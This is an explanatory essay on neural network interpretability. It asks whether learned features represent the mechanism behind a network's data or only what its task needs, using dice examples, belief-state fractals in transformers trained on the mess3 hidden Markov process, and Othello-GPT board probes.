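# Do a Neural Network's Internal Features Describe the Mechanism Behind Its Data, or Only What Its Task Needs?

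## What an internal feature can be accurate about

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It converts an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights and applies a simple non-linear function to the result. The last layer produces an output, such as a label for the photograph or a probability for each word that might come next. The numbers computed in between are called activations. Some patterns in the activations vary with recognisable things. For example, one pattern may strengthen when a photograph contains a wheel, and another when a review is angry. Such a pattern is called a feature, and researchers usually name it after what it varies with.

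A feature's name can suggest more than the evidence supports. In a network that predicts the height of the tide, a feature might track the moon's position, the strength of the moon's pull, or only whether the water is about to rise. "Moon feature" would be a natural label for any of these, but each is accurate about something different.

### How training produces features

A network starts training with random weights. For each example, the network produces an output, a formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right one, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the outputs are good. The activations in the middle of the network change only because changing them lowers the loss, and nobody specifies what they should represent. If two situations differ in the world but require the same output in every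 training example, confusing them does not raise the loss, so the network may come to represent them alike.

It may also keep them apart for no particular reason. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures whose properties they controlled. One set showed a large letter built out of small copies of another letter. Even in an untrained network, a simple decoder could recover either letter from an upper layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training a network to classify one letter made the other harder to recover, but not impossible. In a second set, two properties predicted the label equally well, and the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. The other property was sometimes harder to decode than in an untrained network. So activations can contain information the task doesn't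 need, and training can weaken information that predicts the label when another property predicts it equally well.

Researchers often picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per unit, and a feature as a direction in that space. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write this as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, each $v_i$ is the direction for one feature, and $a_i$ measures how strongly that feature is present. For any given input most of the $a_i$ are zero. The directions need only be nearly perpendicular, which leaves room for more features than units. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the field has no agreed definition of "feature", and that some features concern the input ("apple"), some the intermediate processing, and some the output ("open mouth"). A person who looks only at inputs can easily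 mistake an output feature for a description of the input.

To find the directions without deciding in advance what to look for, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses each list of activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. Someone then looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and labels it. How finely the set divides things up depends partly on the experimenter's settings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses this complication as "feature splitting". In one language model, for instance, a sparse autoencoder produced separate features for prepositions in scientific text and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single feature for English prepositions.

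A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, trained to read a property chosen by the researcher from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is decodable. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one could compute the property itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, also call for checking whether an equally simple function could have read the property directly from the input. For example, tables of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the network did any nontrivial computation to represent it.

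Being able to decode a feature from a network's activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Li and colleagues imagine a layer with two compartments, where the first holds a good model of the world but the rest of the network uses only the second. A probe on the first compartment would succeed, but the result would explain nothing about the output. To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers intervene by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected. The classic example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its units tracked whether the review was favourable. The network generated positive text when they fixed this unit at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

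Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, accept a pattern of activity as a representation only if it can be decoded reliably and intervening on it has the expected effect. They also warn against judging a feature by its strength. In one of their examples, a small network sorted new inputs without error by both an easy property and a hard one, but the easy property accounted for over half of the variation in the last layer before the output and the hard one for only about 5%.

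### Two dice behind a screen

Someone rolls a red die and a blue die out of sight. An assistant sends a network a message that encodes both faces, and the network has to answer questions about the roll.

The generating mechanism is the process that produces the network's inputs. (Interpretability researchers also use "mechanism" for the network's own inner workings.) In this example, its parts are two six-sided dice and the assistant with the code. Its laws are that each face comes up one time in six and that rolling one die does not affect the other. Its hidden state is its condition at a given moment, say red 3 and blue 5, which the message does not show directly. Functional properties are the properties of the roll that affect how well the network does its task. If the task is only to tell whether the sum is even, the evenness of the sum is a functional property, but the exact face of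 the red die is not.

A feature can be accurate about any one of these while giving no information about the others. The phrase "world model" blurs two of them. Some writers, including Li and colleagues, use it to mean only a representation of the hidden state, while others include the laws by which that state changes.

The dice have 36 ordered outcomes. Two outcomes are predictively equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every answer the network has to produce. The network can group equivalent outcomes together without making its answers worse, so the number of groups is the minimum it must distinguish to answer perfectly.

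| Question | What the answer depends on | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | whether the sum is even | 2 |
| What is the sum? | the sum | 11 |
| What will the sum be after a reroll of the red die? | the blue face | 6 |
| Is the sum even now, and what will it be after a reroll of the red die? | the blue face, and whether the red face is even | 12 |
| What is the sum now, and what will it be after a reroll of the red die? | both faces | 36 |
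| What will the sum be after a reroll of whichever die the questioner names? | both faces | 36 |

Red 3 with blue 5 and red 5 with blue 3 both make 8, so a network that only has to report sums can treat them as one case. If the red die is rerolled, the new sum lies between 6 and 11 in the first case and between 4 and 9 in the second. A network that stored only the 8 can't tell which range applies, because it didn't keep the blue die's value.

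*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) generalizes this idea. A function $\phi$ assigns each input $x$ a state $\phi(x)$, and a dataset is consistent with that set of states if every correct answer is a function of the state, $y = g(\phi(x))$. A dataset of odd-or-even answers is consistent with a set of 36 states and also with a set of two, so the answers alone give no reason to prefer the larger set.

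Rerolling a named die, such as the red one, is also an intervention, but on the mechanism rather than on the network's activations. It changes one part and holds the rest fixed, so the right answer depends on how the mechanism divides into parts. A single wheel with eleven unequal sectors, on which 7 comes up six times as often as 2, would produce the same sums as two dice at the same frequencies, but no part of it corresponds to the red die and could be spun again separately.

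Even the last row of the table leaves out most of the mechanism. It requires the network to tell 36 cases apart, but the network could do that with 36 arbitrary codes and a lookup table as well as with two numbers. The network also doesn't need to represent how dice tumble. A computer's random-number generator would give the same probabilities, so no question about the faces could reveal whether they came from dice or the generator.

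Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024) prove, in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, that answering enough varied questions can force a network to encode an estimate of the hidden state behind its data. In their setting, the hidden state is a point with $D$ coordinates. A network receives noisy, distorted measurements of the point and answers several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a flat boundary the point lies on. If there are at least $D$ questions, and their boundaries face in enough different directions, then a network whose probabilities are all correct must encode the best available estimate of the point. The reasoning resembles triangulation. A probability near 0 or 1 means that the point lies far from the boundary, a probability near 1/2 means that it lies close, and enough distances determine its location. The noise is essential because without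 it every answer would be a certain yes or no, which gives no information about distance. With the usual kinds of output function, the estimate is also linearly decodable, so the theory constrains how the network encodes the estimate as well as what it encodes. The recurrent networks and transformers that they trained behaved as predicted.

But the theorem depends on the probabilities being correct and the boundaries being flat, or nearly flat, in the space of the hidden state. It also covers only the hidden state, not the laws that determine it. Richens and Everitt addressed those laws in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), proving that any agent that performs well across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. Agents with narrow goals need to learn far less. *General agents contain world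 models* (2025) shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without learning how likely its environment is to move from one state to another.

There is evidence that language models also keep mainly what a task needs. Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, point out that a reader who only has to say how many objects each box holds can forget which objects they are, as long as no one moves a particular object, such as a key, to another box. They gave models a text puzzle in which an agent moves objects between containers to reach a target arrangement. Fine-tuning (further training on the puzzle) raised the success rate of one model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, from 3% to 88%. Using probes, they found that the fine-tuned models tended to keep information useful for reaching the goal, such as which object to handle next and in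 which direction it lay, rather than a full record of the containers.

### Two starting positions

Many researchers expect that a network which predicts its data well must have modelled the process that produced the data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) formalizes the idea by treating understanding a generation process as approximately inverting it, which means recovering the hidden variables from the data. The view is well argued, since any difference in the process that shows up in the data makes a predictor that ignores it less accurate, and broader data reveals more of these differences. Conant and Ashby's good-regulator theorem of 1970, from control theory, gives the view weaker support than it seems to. Under the theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) treats this as the classical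 statement of the view, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. The newer theorems are more useful because they specify how varied the tasks have to be.

A forum thread titled *The Extraordinary Link Between Deep Neural Networks and the Nature of the Universe* illustrates the opposing view. One commenter had called it a misconception that deep networks succeed by recreating the process that generated their data. Another participant asked why, since a network trained on a simple linear function will probably learn weights that reflect the function's coefficients, and this might generalise. The reply gave the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It might develop a feature for cat-like eyes and one for dog-like eyes, match them across the image, and add up the evidence. Reproducing the process behind the photographs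 would require modelling the biology of cats and dogs, the customs by which people groom and dress them, the physics and physiology of their poses, and the tastes of people who take and keep photographs, none of which the classifier needs.

This seems right about classifiers. The linear function is a special case because the function to learn is also the process that made the data, so a good fit to one is a good fit to the other. With photographs, the function to learn is different from the process that made the data. But the thread also contains a decent reply, that networks might learn rough fragments of the causal structure. A person's presence causes a face to be present, which causes eyes to be present, and a feature for eyes matches that small piece of the mechanism. This is a weaker claim than that networks recreate the process, since it only requires their features to correspond to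 parts of it. It is plausible for eyes, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. If most of the cats in the training photographs sat on sofas, a sofa feature would lower the loss too.

Using a classifier also biases the example. If the network instead had to fill in missing patches of cat photographs, the loss would penalise misplaced whiskers and legs that bend the wrong way. The network would then need information about a fair amount of visible anatomy, though still not about the liver. People on either side can accept the arithmetic of the dice. They disagree about how far down the table ordinary training reaches, and whether a real network, with limited capacity and its own inductive biases, learns only the minimum its task requires.

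### False features and coarse ones

A feature can leave out detail and still be accurate. A network that stores only whether the sum of the two dice is even puts eighteen different rolls into one class, but it correctly represents that their sums are even. The feature would be inaccurate if it switched on for a 3 and a 4. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network reduces a real living room to the robot's state on a floor plan. Omitting the colour of the sofa does not make the plan inaccurate.

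The difficult cases are those in which a feature is accurate but a researcher labels it wrongly. Suppose a network keeps only the sum of a red die and a blue die, and a researcher unaware of this trains a probe to tell whether the red die shows 4 or more. High sums tend to go with high red faces, so a probe that answers "high" when the sum is at least 8 and "low" otherwise is right for 27 of the 36 rolls, or 75%, compared with 50% by chance. The researcher might well conclude that the network has a feature for the red die. An intervention could even appear to confirm this, because pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the network output a larger sum, as a higher red die would. Comparing red 2, blue 6 with red 6, blue 2 would expose the mistake, because the feature is the same for both rolls. The feature is decodable, the network uses it, and it is perfectly accurate about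 the sum.

A feature's label is misleading as a claim about the world wherever the property it names differs from the property the network tracks. A feature labelled "cat" may respond to cat-like eyes, for example, and the label will then be accurate only as long as pictures of cat-like eyes are pictures of cats. A picture of a plush toy with such eyes would make it wrong. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers have long asked what makes an internal state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. The same problem can also affect attempts to control a network. Wattenberg and Viégas cite several reports in which the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for changing it. They suggest, as one possible reason, that a probe may pick up a property of the input that is only roughly correlated with the output.

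How much this matters depends on what the reader wants from the label. An engineer who wants to know whether the vacuum cleaner is about to turn needs only the functional property, so a coarse feature is enough. A scientist who hopes to use a network to discover an unknown law of nature needs the feature to match the mechanism, and a successful probe and a successful intervention together don't establish that match.

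## A three-state random process: the network tracks beliefs about the hidden state

Judging what a feature accurately describes is easier when the process behind the data is completely known, so some researchers train small networks on sequences they generate themselves, usually with a hidden Markov model. This model has a set of internal states. At each step it moves at random to a state, possibly the one it is already in, and emits a symbol. The probabilities depend only on the state it was in before the step. An observer sees the symbols but not the states.

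The process called "mess3" is a hidden Markov model with three states (1, 2 and 3) and three symbols (A, B and C). In the version that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used, the machine stays where it is with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other states with probability 0.05. It then emits a symbol that depends on the state it has reached. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C. Two matrices hold all of this, $Q$ for the moves and $E$ for the symbols:

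$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.075 & 0.075 \\ 0.075 & 0.85 & 0.075 \\ 0.075 & 0.075 & 0.85 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows of $Q$ stand for the present state and its columns for the next one. The rows of $E$ stand for the state reached and its columns for A, B and C. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one matrix for each symbol $x$:

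$$T^{(x)}_{ij} = Q_{ij}\, E_{jx}$$

The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $x$. For instance, the top left entry of $T^{(A)}$ is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, and the entry below it is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425.

### Updating a belief

Someone who knows these matrices can work out from the symbols how likely each state is. The resulting list of three probabilities is a belief state, or belief for short. (This is a technical term, and it doesn't imply that a network believes anything.) When a new symbol $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $\eta$ into a new one:

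$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Before any symbol arrives, the belief is 1/3 for each state. If the first symbol is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose the next symbol is B. The machine may have changed state since the A, so before taking the B into account, the probability of state 1 is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and each of the other states has 0.11375. Multiplying each number by that state's probability of emitting B gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. These add up to 0.163, which was the probability of seeing a B at this point. Dividing by it gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A keeps state 1 well ahead of state 3.

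An optimal predictor needs this belief because the latest symbol isn't enough. The probability that the next symbol is B is about 50% after A and then B, but about 76% after two Bs. Symbols matter less the older they are, but no fixed number of recent symbols is enough for optimal prediction. The belief summarises everything in the history that bears on the future, so two histories that lead to the same belief give the same predictions.

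Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point by the same rule, which shrinks the triangle into a smaller one near corner 1. An observer who was certain of state 1 ends up at (0.990, 0.005, 0.005), and one who was certain of state 2 ends up at (0.374, 0.593, 0.033). B and C shrink the triangle towards the other two corners. The latest symbol therefore determines which of three small triangles the point is in, the symbol before it determines which of three still smaller triangles inside that one, and so on. The points for all possible histories form a fractal, a pattern made of three distorted copies of itself.

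### The fractal inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol in mess3 sequences. It had four layers and 64 activations per position, and it never received the states or the matrices. They then ran every possible input sequence through it, calculated the exact belief for each, and fitted a linear probe from the activations to the beliefs. Using the probe, they found a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional space on which the activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

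Fitting the probe did not create the pattern. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a probe fitted on only 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the rest. When Shai and colleagues shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence had the wrong belief, the probe mapped everything to the middle of the triangle.

The Mess3 results don't show whether the network tracks beliefs about the hidden state or only the next-symbol probabilities it is trained to predict. Given the numbers above, the probability of A coming next is always 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. The next-symbol probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the beliefs' fractal. A feature that carried only these probabilities would have passed all of these tests, much as a feature for the sum of two dice was mistaken for a feature of the red die.

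A second process in the same paper separates the two readings. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues tested how well the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the beliefs themselves. The R² (1 is a perfect fit) was 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit probabilities. So the network distinguished beliefs that differ only in what they imply for later bits. This information was spread over several layers, and the last layer, which only has to supply the next bit, did not contain all of it.

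The trained networks represent the beliefs linearly, but the task does not require this. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

They also left open whether the network uses the plane they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on the same mess3 network by moving the activations towards a chosen belief and comparing the output with what that belief implies. With ordinary regression, the method of the original study, the probe decoded beliefs almost perfectly, but moving the activations along its directions barely changed the output, leaving an error of 0.21. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded beliefs about forty times less accurately, yet its directions steered the output with an error of only 0.002. The methods differ because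 ordinary regression puts heavy weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary, provided they correlate slightly with the belief. So the network does use a plane that carries the belief, but not the one that decodes best. Because the test was on mess3, it can't show whether the network uses that plane as a belief or as a set of next-symbol probabilities.

### A correct belief from a different procedure

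Bayesian updating processes a sequence one symbol at a time, computing each belief from the previous one. A transformer processes all positions in parallel. Its attention component gives each position a weighted sum of information from earlier positions, with no negative weights. A single layer therefore can't use the belief after the third symbol to compute the belief after the fourth.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one-layer transformers do instead on mess3. Attention builds approximately this quantity:

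$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the starting belief, $S_d$ is the hidden state at the current position $d$, and $z_s$ is the symbol at position $s$. Each term is the correction that one symbol would justify if the observer had seen no others. If $x$ is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, the correction from a symbol $n$ steps back is multiplied by $(1-3x)^n$. The attention weights in the trained networks decayed at almost exactly this rate.

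The sum is an approximation because it treats every symbol as separate evidence. In one version from the paper, $x$ is 0.15 and each state emits its favoured symbol with probability 0.6. After ten As in a row, the sum gives state 1 a probability of 0.92, while the exact belief is 0.82. The activations after attention therefore form a different fractal from that of the exact beliefs. The rest of the layer, which works on each position separately, then bends it into approximately the right shape. The formula fits best when the favoured symbol has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually less well outside that range.

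The account also predicts that networks with a single attention unit (a "head") should get the geometry wrong when $x$ is greater than 1/3. The machine then tends to leave whatever state it is in, so an A one step ago is evidence against state 1 now. Representing this requires a negative weight, which a single head can't supply. One-head networks did get the geometry wrong, and networks with two heads got it right.

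So the final feature can be accurate about the hidden state even though the network's steps resemble neither the machine's behaviour nor textbook Bayesian updating. The network does reflect one of the machine's laws, because its attention weights decay at a rate that matches how quickly the influence of the machine's past states fades. A probe for the current belief would not detect this, because the match is in how the network weighs past symbols.

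In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 small transformers on mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as the original study. The error in the decoded beliefs and the excess prediction loss both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. But in a single run of 100 million steps, the belief error eventually rose again and then began to level off. A transformer of finite size can't compute the exact beliefs, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may converge on a nearby representation that it can compute. The study varied only the length of training, so it doesn't show whether larger networks would represent the beliefs more accurately.

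### Processes made of several parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's features divide up in the same way as the mechanism, a question raised by the dice example. They ran five small processes side by side, three of them copies of mess3, and combined the five outputs at each step into one of 432 symbols. A symbol's label did not show that it had parts.

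Representing a belief over every combination of the five parts' hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but keeping a separate belief for each part takes only 10 in total and loses no information if the parts are independent given the symbols. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. Each part had its own subspace of about two dimensions, nearly perpendicular to the others. This held even in networks wide enough to represent all 242 dimensions.

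They then replaced some of the symbols with random ones. The five processes still ran independently, but an observer who can't tell a genuine symbol from a random one can no longer keep five separate beliefs without losing accuracy. The networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was strong, they later used more dimensions to capture what the first 10 missed. This looks like an inductive bias towards separate parts, not just a response to the loss. Here the bias matched the source's real structure, but it would presumably also lead networks to represent separate parts when the source has none.

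### Belief states in language models

All these networks were trained on one artificial process for a very long time. The evidence from large language models is weaker. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompted language models with long sequences from hidden Markov models, without further training. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe with enough dimensions could decode the exact belief almost perfectly from the first layer onwards. But when the hidden state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, changing the activations in the earliest layers had no useful effect on the prediction. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was decodable but no intervention worked.

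Dai and colleagues also compared several algorithms that the models might be running. Steering worked best with a prediction based on a short window of recent symbols, and they conclude that the models use such approximations instead of full Bayesian updating. They may be right, but the comparison somewhat favours this candidate, because what they inserted was already a prediction of the next symbol.

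Two other studies looked for belief geometry in models trained on more natural text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a language model wrote text while the experimenters steered it along sparse-autoencoder directions, in an order set by a hidden Markov chain. Transformers that learned from this text developed the expected belief geometry. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts without knowing what the hidden states might be. In five of the 13 candidate groups of features, the features combined predicted the next word better than any one of them alone. Only one of those five, apparently related to grammatical person, also showed promise in steering tests. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

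### Mechanisms that the data cannot tell apart

Even in mess3, where the fit is nearly perfect, the network has not identified the machine that produced its data. The mess3 machine moves to a state and then emits a symbol from it. Another machine with the same three states and the same probabilities could emit a symbol from its present state and then move. If both start in a random state, they produce every possible sequence with the same probability.

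The two machines are still different mechanisms, and the same symbols justify different beliefs about their hidden states. After a single A, the probability of state 1 is 0.85 for the machine that moves first and 0.7725 for the machine that emits first, because the latter has moved since it emitted the A. In general, the belief about the emit-first machine is 0.05 plus 0.85 times the belief about the move-first machine, for every state and every history. A linear probe that reads one belief can therefore read the other after a simple rescaling. The fractal that Shai and colleagues found in 2024 fits both machines equally well, although they used only one of them.

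This is one case of a general rule. For any hidden Markov model, the probability of a sequence is

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n) = \eta\, T^{(x_1)} \cdots T^{(x_n)}\, \mathbf{1}$$

Let $M$ be any invertible matrix whose rows each add up to 1. Replacing $\eta$ with $\eta M$ and every $T^{(x)}$ with $M^{-1} T^{(x)} M$ does not change the probability of any sequence. In the product, each $M$ cancels against the $M^{-1}$ that follows it, and the last $M$ has no effect because $M\mathbf{1} = \mathbf{1}$. If $M$ is the matrix of mess3's transition probabilities, the result is the emit-first machine. Other choices of $M$ can put negative numbers in the matrices, so that they no longer describe moves between ordinary states. Such a model is called a generalised hidden Markov model, and it still gives valid probabilities for the symbols.

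*Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) shows how to check whether two models are equivalent in this sense. Comparing a finite list of probabilities is enough, because every model reduces to a smallest generalised model and equivalent models reduce to the same one. A network could recover at most this smallest model from the symbols alone, because anything else about the source, such as extra states that make no difference to the output, does not affect the data.

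Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, report a result that might seem to go further. They trained networks on sequences from a process they call the Bloch Walk, which a single qubit can generate but no ordinary hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. A qubit is the simplest quantum system, and physicists picture its state as a point in a ball. For this process, the beliefs lie on a flat disc through the ball, and each of the four symbols moves the point towards a different place on the disc's edge. Transformers and several kinds of recurrent network all developed activations that mapped linearly onto the disc. The angles between beliefs matched the theory with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a classical alternative. The paper describes this as discovering "the genuinely quantum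 nature of the minimal representation".

The experiment shows that networks learn a compact summary of the past, which can be described in quantum or classical terms. It doesn't show that they learned a compact quantum process instead of the classical one that generated their data. The classical alternative in the experiment was an approximation that remembers only the last three symbols, so it would not have generated the training data. An exact classical machine does exist, but it has infinitely many states. Its hidden state is a point on the disc. It emits a symbol with probabilities that depend on the point, then moves the point by a fixed rule. For this machine the disc is the set of hidden states, while for the qubit it is a set of beliefs about a quantum state. The activations fit both equally well, and Riechers and colleagues say that the geometry depends only on the process, not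 on what generates it.

As with rerolling one of the dice, intervening on the source can distinguish the two machines. Suppose someone sets a mess3 machine to state 1 and observes the next symbol. A machine that moves before emitting will emit an A with probability 0.7725, while one that emits before moving will do so with probability 0.85. A network trained on records of such interventions would benefit from representing the two machines differently, but it could not learn the difference from sequences produced by an undisturbed machine.

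## Othello: the board, the legal moves and the rules

In the board game Othello, the moves so far determine the position exactly, whereas an observer of mess3 can never be certain of its hidden state. The position is the hidden state that a network trained on lists of moves might or might not represent. Othello also has written rules (its law) and an obvious functional property, the set of legal moves. Researchers can therefore check separately whether a network represents the position, the rules and the legal moves.

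Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Four discs fill the centre squares at the start, and Black moves first. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's discs lies between the new disc and another of the player's own. The discs on that line then change colour. A player who has no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

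Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, each represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols. They trained the network only to predict the next symbol, and never gave it the board, the colours of the discs or the rules, or told it that C4 is next to B4. Since the moves were random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero.

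After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. To check that it had not memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that never opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. That network's error rate was only 0.02%.

Different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. If a line has an empty square, then two of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own, the player can move in the empty square. The move would still be legal if the second of the opponent's discs were the player's, but it would flip one disc instead of two. Unless that disc affects a move along another line, both boards allow the same moves, and a network that only had to list the current legal moves could treat them as one case. But the disc's colour may decide whether a later move along a crossing line is legal, so the two boards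 are not equivalent for predicting the rest of the game.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues first trained a linear probe to classify each square as black, white or empty, but it was wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer. A small nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so the low error rate depended on what the network had learned.

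To find out whether the network used this information, they changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network wrongly included or left out an average of 2.7 moves without the edit and 0.12 with it. The method even worked for boards that cannot arise in a legal game and so could not have been in the training data.

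Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe is enough if each disc is labelled "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white. This change raised accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. It also made editing simpler, since adding one direction to the activations changed a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors on average.

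*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that coding discs as "mine" or "yours" is natural for the task, because legality depends only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and a linear probe can't express that either-or condition. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert between this coding and black/white, so the network loses no information about the board by using "mine" and "yours".

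The same result appears in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello and found that all seven learned the board layout and had highly similar board features.

Some evidence also suggests that the features divide up as the board does, into squares and their labels. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and a label. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) builds these directions from one vector per square, one vector per label, and a matrix that combines them. This probe matched the linear probe's 99% accuracy with about 58% as many parameters, and edits based on it changed the predicted moves as expected. A plot of the square vectors showed the board's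 rows and columns. The network was given only arbitrary symbols for the squares, so it must have learned this geometry from which moves were legal at each point in a game. However, the probe's design assumes that squares and labels are separable, and using 52 dimensions to describe 64 squares is only a modest saving.

### Many local rules

A person who follows a game from its move list updates the board after each move. Like the one-layer transformers trained on mess3, Othello-GPT has too few layers to do this, so it must compute the current board in another way. Nanda and colleagues still found that the network represents which discs the latest move flipped, and that changing this feature alters its predictions.

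Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 concluded that it relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from that work. One neuron (a single unit of the network) follows the rule that if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. This is often true, but the move at A4 may have been legal because of a diagonal, in which case the pieces on this line may not have flipped. Other rules presumably correct such mistakes.

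Singh and colleagues automated the search for rules of this kind. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict the neuron's activity. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a particular pattern that makes a particular square playable.

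They then tested whether the neurons do what the trees suggest. For each square, they chose two patterns that would each make it a legal move and switched off the neurons for the first. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where the first pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where the second did. So the neurons are fairly specific to their patterns. But in most positions the move kept a substantial part of its probability, and Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other mechanisms that their method misses.

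Othello's rule for legal moves fits in a sentence because it is the same for every square and direction. Listing a separate case for each starting square, direction and number of flanked discs gives 960 patterns. A layer with 2,048 neurons has room for all of them, and a network that used them would have the same loss as one that used the general rule if its predictions were equally good.

The network also doesn't always need the full board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does, and that this becomes more common towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of those are playable, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the board features still changed the predictions in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both methods in parallel.

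### Does the network learn new tasks in terms of the board?

A network that represents the board and uses it to predict moves may still not rely on it when learning another task. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* introduces a test for this, the inductive bias probe, which fine-tunes the network on small new tasks whose answers depend only on the board and examines how the network extrapolates. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not read activations.

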